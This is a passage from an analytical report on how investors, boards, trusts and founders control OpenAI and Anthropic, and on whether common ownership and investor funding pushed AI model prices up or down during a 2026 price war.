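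OpenAI had wanted to restructure before SoftBank made it a condition. In December 2024, three months before the deal, it announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI said investors putting in such large sums needed conventional shares. By its own account, then, investors as a group strongly influenced the plan. SoftBank later set a deadline for the restructuring and made funding depend on meeting it.

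SoftBank's condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, and OpenAI could have met it with or without the nonprofit in control. Public officials had more influence over whether the nonprofit kept control. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its original plan to loosen the nonprofit's control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants.

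By the autumn, SoftBank also had a lot to lose if OpenAI missed the deadline. OpenAI's value had risen well above $260 billion, and SoftBank had already booked a profit of ¥1.18 trillion on shares it had not yet bought. A failed restructuring would have reduced its December purchase by $12.5 billion. SoftBank might well have extended the deadline to keep its right to buy those shares cheaply. The condition therefore probably influenced when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did.

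### What the Foundation and Microsoft kept

The restructuring put OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company, which OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. This power does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, so the sale of new shares in March 2026 diluted its claim on profits but not its control of the board.

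The same memorandum gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to halt a model's release, even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, and no investor has a vote on the committee.

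Aprill's doubt is about the Foundation's directors, many of whom also sit on the company's board, where she thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. But Aprill points out that outsiders find it hard to judge how well any of this works, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

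After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and the right to use its technology until 2032, but it cannot appoint a director. It took an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Most of its remaining influence comes from the technology licence and OpenAI's Azure contract.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board could not sustain a decision that investors opposed, even though the investors had no vote. On 17 November the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and no right to block the dismissal.

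Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026), and the directors gave in. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to the revolt and to "huge pressure from investors". The two are hard to separate, because investors' strongest influence seems to have worked through the employees. The directors could have withstood complaints from shareholders, but not the loss of almost the whole staff. The staff could make that threat only because Microsoft had the money and computing power to employ them all. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since a group of investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them and might no longer do so.

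An independent review for OpenAI found that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust. Fortune, however, reports that safety concerns were part of the reason, and many people remember the episode as investors defeating a board that was worried about safety. If the review is right, the case is weak evidence of how investors would react to a decision to delay a dangerous model. It does show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can have very little effect if the staff can get jobs elsewhere.

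The Foundation can replace every director, but even after the 2025 restructuring it can't make employees stay or investors join the next round.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has divided control between a trust and its seven co-founders. It has five classes of ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and only two of them carry a claim on profits:

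| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
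| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust has five seats for trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their successors by majority vote. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trustees' independence as a way for them to weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders.

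The trustees' power is to choose Anthropic's directors. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus cited in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and it has been able to fill four of the seven seats since February 2026.

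The other three seats go to a general vote, in which the founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders have this majority even though they own little of the company. Dario Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Class F share expires only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds it.

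*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board seat that investors had before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Under an earlier charter, certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. By September 2026, the charter gave the investors' director only one special power. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of new shares without that director's approval, provisions protecting the preferred investors against dilution would take effect.

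Razavi was still on the board in late October, but the founders can now decide who holds that seat at the next election. Investors appear to have agreed to this. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the new structure. Investors probably valued a stock-market listing, which would let them sell their shares, more than one seat out of seven.

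Investors often accept such terms. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Technology companies listed this way since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. They don't prove that founder control improves a company, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on it.

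### Who can overrule the trust?

The board's nominating committee must approve the trust's choice for one of the trust's four seats, the "designated" seat, and any decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust.

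So the trust can fill three seats without anyone's consent, the same number as the founders. It may need the employees' support to fill the fourth, which would give it a majority.

In practice, the trust lacked a majority for much of 2026. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. That left three trust directors on a board of six. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

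The rules for overruling the trust altogether have changed. Under an older charter, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), holders of 85% of the voting power could change the trust's powers, or shareholders could use a second route that required, among other things, the support of 75% of the founders' voting shares. By loops' reading, the September 2026 charter contained no such override. It allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. loops infers that any other way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

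Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the listed company's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares probably exist partly for this purpose, since they carry votes only on a few protected matters. The old figures of 85% and 75% don't indicate what majority is now needed to overrule the trust.

Before the listing, critics worried that outside investors might overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It pointed to a clause that let long-standing groups of shareholders enforce the trust agreement in court. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave a partial answer, citing an independent person who said that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break their own rules. Its author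 had not been able to check this.

The listing has made the critics' original worry less serious, because the founders now have more votes than all other shareholders combined. It has also made the trust more dependent on the founders and staff. They know far more about the technology than investors do, but many of them own Anthropic shares, which the trustees are not supposed to own.

### What Amazon, Google and the public can do

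Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic between them, but neither can vote on ordinary matters. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they become voting Class A shares. By a rough count, a buyer of Amazon's entire stake would have less than a tenth of the general vote, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of it.

Members of the public who buy Anthropic shares get one vote per share. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes would count only if most of the founders could not agree. The founders' share of the vote would then be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders would decide the question. The founders would still have a say, because their Class A shares, about 240 million each, make up roughly a fifth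 of the class.

Public shareholders will have more influence if the founders' share expires. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer needs more than one annual election to replace the board. Even without staggered terms, public shareholders could not elect a majority while the trust kept its four seats.

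For now, a dissatisfied shareholder can complain publicly, sell or go to court. If many sold at once, they could hurt Anthropic by lowering the value of its employees' shares and the price it could get for new ones.

### Who can enforce the public purpose?

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law does not tell them how much weight to give each. Under the same duty, they could defend delaying a profitable model because they thought it unsafe, or releasing it because the revenue would pay for safety research.

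凤凰网 reports that this status protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. That is broadly right. Delaware's courts will accept how directors balance the two if the directors were well informed, had no personal interest in the decision and reached one that a person of sound judgement could approve. But an investor could still sue by arguing that the directors had ignored shareholders' interests altogether.

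Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. People harmed by an Anthropic model might have other legal claims, but they cannot bring this one, even though the directors are supposed to consider their interests. In an unlisted company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

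Anthropic's listing has made its public purpose much easier to enforce, because shareholders can now sue over it with $2 million of shares rather than 2% of the company. At the listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, while a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. A charity or a wealthy critic could afford the smaller stake and ask a court whether the directors had neglected the public. They would probably find it hard to win, because the courts give directors so much discretion.

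OpenAI is still unlisted, and 2% of it was worth about $17 billion at the spring valuation. Few holders own that much, among them the Foundation and the largest investors. But California's attorney general can put pressure on OpenAI without owning any shares, because the office supervises the Foundation as a charity and has the signed memorandum. Anthropic is not controlled by a charity, so charity regulators have no similar power over it.

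### Do these structures protect safety decisions from investors?

Supporters of Anthropic's structure argue that it lets the company make expensive decisions for safety. Reuters says the company has insulated itself from investor pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that people familiar with the plan gave the same purpose for the founders' extra votes. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to release a model that the board thought dangerous, it could not vote out the directors, and an activist fund could not buy enough shares to do so.

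Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, is less sure that the structure settles who would make such a decision. He told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on releases. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of its current members, mostly in public health, economics, national security and physics, partly support his view.

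Sceptics reply that a lab needing tens of billions of dollars a year has to satisfy the people who provide it, regardless of its charter. They can point to Altman's dismissal, SoftBank's condition and Dario Amodei's own worry about investors' "soft power". As a smaller piece of evidence, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an attempt to sound like a normal company by playing down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Since a prospectus is written for investors, its tone suggests that Anthropic cares what they think even when they cannot outvote it.

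The strength of this argument depends on how soon the lab needs more money. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Irish Times, predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Both can be right, because far more of Anthropic's computing bill falls due later.

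But Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Added to the $132 billion it had in September, that makes about $249 billion, enough to pay the next year's commitments more than three times over without any revenue. Its directors could therefore turn down an investor's demand in 2027 with little immediate harm to the company. OpenAI still relies on private funding rounds, so a refusal from its main investors would hurt it much more, even though the Foundation's formal control over its board is at least as strong as the trust's over Anthropic's.

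The founders also have a financial interest of their own, despite their voting power. At the listing price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which weakens the personal motive, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support. They might approve a risky release to support the share price even if no investor asked them to.

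## Do investors push the price of AI up or down?

A lab can make its shares more valuable by charging customers more, or by charging less and winning more of them. Investors could encourage either. Wealthy investors can fund a lab to sell below cost until its rivals give up, which means low prices at first and perhaps high ones later. But investors who own shares in several labs gain little when one lab takes customers from another, so they may prefer all the labs to keep their prices up.

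### Outlasting a rival

The economist Lester Telser analysed the first possibility in *Cutthroat Competition and the Long Purse* (1966). Suppose two firms sell the same product at the same cost, but one has more cash or can borrow more. The richer firm cuts its price below cost. The poorer firm has to match the cut or lose its customers, so both lose money until the poorer one runs out. The survivor then raises its price and earns back what it lost.

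Telser also saw why firms might seldom do this. The richer firm often has more customers, so it loses more money during the price war. If the poorer firm has $10 billion and loses $1 billion a month, it can last ten months. A rival with three times as many customers would lose $3 billion a month and need more than $30 billion to outlast it. Both firms would do better if the richer one bought the other at the start. The plan also fails if the poorer firm can raise more money, and investors should be willing to provide it if they expect the firm to be profitable after the price war.

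*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors might refuse to keep funding a firm after poor results. Investors can't easily tell whether managers are reporting profits honestly, so they threaten to stop funding the firm if it reports poor results. But a richer rival can then cut its prices to cause those results and make the investors withdraw. Investors can make such price cuts less tempting by promising to keep funding the firm after a bad year, but that promise weakens their hold over the managers.

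In both accounts, the price war pays only if the survivor can later charge more. Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argue in *Venture Predation* (2023) that early investors can profit before then by selling their shares to later investors who expect the company to dominate its market. The early investors keep that profit even if the company never does.

### SoftBank, Uber and WeWork

SoftBank's first Vision Fund tried something close to the long-purse strategy in the late 2010s, with different results at the ride-hailing company Uber and the office-rental company WeWork.

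In January 2018 SoftBank bought about 15% of Uber, a stake it later moved into the Vision Fund. SoftBank's group paid most of the money to earlier shareholders and only about $1.25 billion to Uber. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had paid Uber $3.5 billion in 2016. Uber used its investors' money to keep fares low and pay drivers bonuses, and lost $8.5 billion in 2019. Its main American rival, Lyft, survived by raising its own money. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, the year after SoftBank sold its last shares at an average of $41.47, about 20% more than it had paid.

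In Southeast Asia, Uber's price war ended quickly. SoftBank, an investor in Uber, was also a large shareholder in Grab, Uber's competitor there. Rajeev Misra, who ran SoftBank's Vision Fund, publicly urged Uber to concentrate on its core markets in the Americas, Europe and Australia. In March 2018 Uber sold its Southeast Asian business to Grab for a 27.5% stake in Grab. Uber had its own reasons to sell, since it was losing money in the region and preparing to list its shares. Singapore's competition authority found that Grab's fares, net of discounts, rose by 10 to 15% after the sale, and fined both companies.

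WeWork had a richer backer, SoftBank, than its biggest competitor, IWG. It offered rivals' tenants large discounts to move and lost about $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion, but it never drove IWG out. When WeWork tried to list in 2019, stock-market investors balked at its losses, and it nearly ran out of cash within weeks. SoftBank rescued it, but it went bankrupt in 2023.

### Owning shares in both rivals

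SoftBank's position between Uber and Grab is an example of common ownership. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, provide a way to estimate how such overlaps might affect prices. They assume that managers try to serve their shareholders' whole portfolios, and pay most attention to the shareholders with the most control. The managers of lab A then value each dollar of lab B's profit at:

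weight on B's profit = Σ(c × b) ÷ Σ(c × a)

For each shareholder in lab A, *a* is the fraction of lab A they own, *b* is the fraction of lab B they own, and *c* is their share of control over lab A. Σ means adding up over all of lab A's shareholders. If the weight is 0, lab A's managers ignore lab B's profit, and if it is 1, they set prices as if the two labs were one company.

Assume that control is proportional to shares and that any shareholder not mentioned is too small to matter. In this formula, a single shareholder with 35% of lab A and nothing in lab B then has about the same effect as OpenAI's four largest stakes of roughly 23%, 22%, 13% and 5%.

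If a fund also owns 2% of each lab, the weight is (0.02 × 0.02) / (0.35² + 0.02²), or 0.0004 / 0.1229, which is about 0.3%. Lab A's managers therefore treat a dollar lost by lab B as a loss of about a third of a cent. If the fund owns only 1% of each lab, the weight is below 0.1%.

If the fund is replaced by an investor that owns 6% of lab A and 15% of lab B, much like Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, the top becomes 0.06 × 0.15, or 0.009, and the bottom becomes 0.1261, so the weight is about 7%. If a price cut would earn lab A $100 million and cost lab B $500 million, lab A's managers would count the net benefit as about $64 million and still go ahead. They would hold back only if lab B would lose more than fourteen times what lab A gained.

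Votes matter as much as the size of the stake. Lab B's managers would put a weight of about 6% on lab A's profit if the investor's 15% carried ordinary votes and lab B also had a separate 35% owner. If the shares carry no votes, the investor's *c* is zero, which makes the numerator and the weight zero. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon can't appoint OpenAI's directors. On a strict reading, then, the 7% is also too high, and Amazon's two stakes give neither lab a reason to compete less hard with the other. State funds such as MGX may have ordinary votes at Anthropic, but their stakes are too small to change the result much.

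A company's non-voting stake in a competitor can still affect how it sets its own prices. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models. If a Gemini price cut reduces Anthropic's profit by a dollar, Google loses about 13 cents through its shares. Microsoft has a similar reason not to undercut OpenAI too much. This incentive is larger than any the formula gives for the shared investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, though there is no sign that Google or Microsoft has kept a price up because of it.

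### Did shared owners raise air fares?

The best-known evidence that common ownership raises prices comes from American airlines, whose largest shareholders include many of the same fund managers. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) measured common ownership on each route by combining weights like those above with each airline's share of passengers. They compared fares as common ownership changed over time, and estimated that it made tickets 3 to 7% more expensive on the average route. They also tested this using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of the fund manager Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes more than others for reasons unrelated to fares.

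O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, objected that the empirical work was "not well tethered to economic theory". One problem is that the measure of common ownership includes airlines' market shares, which themselves depend on fares. An airline that became more popular could raise its fares and gain passengers at the same time, which would change the measure even if no shareholder had bought or sold stock. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and concluded that the measure's link with fares came from the market shares rather than from who owned or controlled the airlines.

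O'Brien also pointed out that economists don't know how ownership turns into control. In the example above, if the 35% owner sold its shares to thousands of small investors, the fund with 2% of each lab would be the only sizeable shareholder, and the formula would raise its weight from 0.3% to nearly 100%. Few people would expect a 2% shareholder to have that much influence in practice.

The airline estimates are therefore disputed, and they would be hard to apply to AI even if they were right. The airlines' shared owners could vote for directors, while the largest shared owner of OpenAI and Anthropic has almost no say in either board.

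### How far prices fell in 2026

Developers usually pay for a model by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Labs charge separately for the text a customer sends in, the text the model writes, and "cached" text that the model has already processed and can reuse more cheaply. OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by up to 80% in 2025, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*. The cuts came much faster in the second half of 2026. The main ones, in dollars per million tokens, were:

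| Date in 2026 | Lab and model | Earlier price (input / output / cached) | New price (input / output / cached) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40, for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
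| 22 September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| 26 October | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra | 2 / 12 / not stated | 1 / 5 / 0.05 |

For a new model, the earlier price is that of the version it replaced. The last row comes from 吕 and OpenAI's July price list, and the others come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The change to Fable matters a great deal to programmers, though it looks small, because a coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so cached text makes up most of the bill. Woolf estimates that the change made Fable 70 to 75% cheaper for that kind of work.

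Woolf also cites figures from Vercel, a company that passes developers' requests to many models. By the autumn, its customers were paying 43% of what they had paid per token in April, although their total spending had risen.

Some of these cuts were responses to competitors. In mid-July, Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a 75% cut to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. Two weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that labs often wait months after a launch before lowering a price, but OpenAI had waited three weeks. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 after an introductory offer, but in August it made the lower price permanent. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reported that the two labs released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September.

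The timing suggests that common ownership does not strongly keep prices up. Amazon, which already owned a large stake in Anthropic, finished paying for its OpenAI shares in July. The two labs then shared more of their ownership than ever before, yet they fought their fiercest price war to date. Prices might have fallen further with separate owners, but the overlap did not prevent large cuts.

### Cheaper computing or investors' money?

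A lab can afford a lower price if it has found a cheaper way to run the model, accepts less profit on each sale, or has someone else cover a loss. Investors pay for the customer's discount only in the last case. PitchBook's (2026) note on Anthropic's pricing attributes a lower price to either better economics or a subsidy, which omits the case where a lab had a wide margin and gave some of it up.

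OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to years of improvements in its models and the systems that run them (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). It says its Sol model rewrote some of the low-level software, which helped reduce the cost of serving "the model" by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient.

Even if those two savings are separate and compound, they lower the cost of running Luna by only about 30%. Suppose Luna cost OpenAI 30 cents for every dollar it charged before the savings, in line with the average margin on its paying users described below. A 30% saving would bring that cost down to 21 cents, but after the 80% price cut OpenAI was charging only 20 cents for the same work. Luna may well have been cheaper to run than that, since it is a small model and OpenAI did not list every saving. But the two savings OpenAI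 named would not have covered the price cut by themselves. Pressure from competitors probably decided the size and timing of the cut, and lower costs made it affordable or nearly so.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for Opus 5.5's lower prices, saying the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". The explanation is easier to believe in this case because Anthropic cut the main prices by only 20%, though it cut the cached price by 60%.

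### What the margins show

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. If investors were subsidizing low prices for ordinary customers, gross margin would be negative or close to zero.

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warns that this figure does not give a gross margin, because it includes computing that Anthropic uses to develop new models. The computing used to serve customers therefore cost at most 58% of revenue, so on average customers paid more than that computing cost.

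The same figure was about 72% in the first quarter and 48% in the second. Anthropic attributes the fall in its profit margin from the second quarter to the third mainly to computing it rented at short notice. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million over the same period. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. If customers had bought as much at the old prices, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin would have been about 18% instead of 15%.

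Anthropic therefore gave up some profit to cut prices but did not need investors to cover the difference. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. The adjusted margin overstates Anthropic's profitability because it leaves out the shares the company gives its staff, which dilute every investor's stake. Even so, Anthropic depends far less on investors than it did in early 2025.

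OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, so its margins come from press reports and estimates. They vary widely because they count different things:

| Estimate | Period | Margin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muppidi | January 2024 | 35% | Running models for paying users |
| Muppidi | End of 2024 | 52% | Running models for paying users |
| Muppidi | October 2025 | 70% | Running models for paying users |
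| PitchBook and Sacra | 2025 | 33% | All users, including those who pay nothing |
| Epoch AI | One generation of models | About 30% | $4 billion of computing against $6 billion of revenue |

The first three figures come from *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, in which Muppidi cites a person with knowledge of OpenAI's finances. They are the best evidence that lower computing costs paid for the price cuts of 2024 and 2025. If investors had subsidized the cuts, the margin on paying users would have shrunk as prices fell, but it doubled. The figures end before the price war of 2026, and OpenAI may have given up some of that margin since.

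The 33% margin is much lower than Muppidi's 70%, mainly because it includes the cost of serving free users. PitchBook (2026), in a note on OpenAI, estimates that 910 million people used ChatGPT without paying and that serving them cost about $2.9 billion, or just over $3 each. Sacra puts OpenAI's total cost of running its models in 2025 at $8.4 billion, which at a 33% margin implies revenue of about $12.5 billion. Without the cost of free users, the margin would have been about 56%. Muppidi's figure is higher than that partly because it covers a single month near the end of a year in which costs were falling. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different method and reached a margin of about 30%, close to the 33% figure.

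These margins leave out training, research and most salaries. Once they are included, OpenAI loses a lot of money. Its adjusted operating margin was −122% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report by The Information that Zitron cites. So investors were paying for OpenAI to develop new models and offer a free version of ChatGPT, while its paying customers more than covered the cost of serving them.

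Whether this counts as selling below cost depends on whether training costs are included. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ordinary tests for predatory pricing would probably leave that expense out. But a lab that stops training new models soon loses its customers. A competitor without rich investors would have to charge enough to recover its training costs, which OpenAI doesn't have to do yet. In this sense, investors' money keeps prices down, even though each sale may be profitable on its own.

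### Subscriptions that lose money on heavy users

A lab can more easily lose money on particular customers when it charges a fixed monthly fee. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because subscribers used it much more than expected. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Code, its programming agent. It said one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. In August 2025 it introduced weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

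Such figures overstate the loss because they value usage at the list price, not the lab's cost. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 and uses tokens worth $3,000 at list price, which cost the lab $1,000 to produce. The lab loses $800. It can cover that loss from the many subscribers who pay the same fee and use much less, and it needs investors' money only if the plan loses money overall. No published figures show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's plans lose money overall.

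Businesses have already lost much of this discount. The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic* reports that flat fees had long hidden the rising cost of AI agents, and most providers have since moved business customers to paying for what they use. Work that used to cost a heavy user $200 a month can now cost several thousand, even though the price of each token has fallen. Anthropic's self-service plan for larger companies starts at $20 a seat and charges for usage at the same rates developers pay.

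Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and usage charges the rest, so cheap subscriptions can't explain most of what its customers pay. They make more sense as a way to attract programmers who later persuade their employers to buy Claude. Investors could wait for those purchases in 2025, when Anthropic's sales did not yet cover its computing bill.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

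Free users don't cover the cost of serving them, so OpenAI has turned to advertising, which Altman called a "last resort" in 2024. In early 2026 it started testing ads for people using ChatGPT free or on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay ad-free.

Sacra reports that OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by August. That is about a third of what PitchBook estimated free users cost, though the estimate is older and the number of users has since grown. It is about 2.5% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was at an annual rate of $40 billion in July.

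OpenAI's need for money partly explains the advertisements in ChatGPT, and its investors, who bought shares at very high prices, want to see profits. But a company with over a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, would have reason to consider advertising whoever owned it. Google and Meta have funded free services this way for decades. Advertising also lets OpenAI keep ChatGPT free with less money from investors, which makes a long price war somewhat easier to sustain.

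### Could one lab outlast the others?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily drive the other out. In Telser's account, the richer firm wins because its rival runs out of money, and neither lab is close to doing so. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before its listing, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the spring.

Bolton and Scharfstein's version fits a little better, because some investors have tied their money to results. Google can withhold about $10 billion from Anthropic if its revenue misses certain targets. OpenAI could in principle cut prices, slow Anthropic's sales and cost it that money, but losing $10 billion would make little difference to Anthropic now. OpenAI is more exposed, because the private investors it still relies on will judge it partly on how it does against Anthropic.

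Chinese labs make it even harder for a survivor to raise prices later. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so other companies can run the models themselves. Bankrupting DeepSeek would not take its existing models off the market. In June 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic's Fable cost about 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some customers were saving up to 95% by using cheap models for most of their work. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies from Silicon Valley to Europe doing the same.

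Customers can also leave quickly. Woolf notes that a programmer can change models by adjusting a setting. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A lab that won a price war and then doubled its prices would probably lose many customers to the models still available.

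Being able to absorb losses for longer could be a bigger advantage against small labs. A new company that wants to train a frontier model has to match prices that don't cover OpenAI's training costs, and it may not find investors willing to cover years of losses. This could keep competitors out of the market even if OpenAI doesn't intend it to. The effect is hard to measure because labs that never start leave no accounts to examine.

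### Has an investor influenced a price?

No public document or statement appears to show an investor influencing what OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI charges. By contrast, SoftBank's Misra said openly which markets Uber should concentrate on, and Uber then left one where SoftBank owned shares in its rival. Nobody has published similar advice from SoftBank to OpenAI or from Amazon to Anthropic.

This is only weak evidence that no such influence exists, because investors can talk to executives in private and the labs have not published all their agreements with shareholders. Google's revenue targets are the closest thing to a documented link, but they don't push prices in one direction, because Anthropic could meet them by charging more or by charging less and selling much more.

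The stock market may have more influence than any single shareholder. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic needed to show Wall Street that they had sustainable businesses before they listed. Anthropic cut the price of Opus about a month before it filed publicly to list. On the day it filed, OpenAI halved the price of Terra. These cuts are surprising, since investors like to see profits. 吕 interprets the Terra cut as an attempt to win large volumes of routine business work when OpenAI needed steadier income to pay for its computing. If that is right, investors' demand for revenue was pushing the price down.

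## How do investors' commitments decide how much computing capacity is built, and where?

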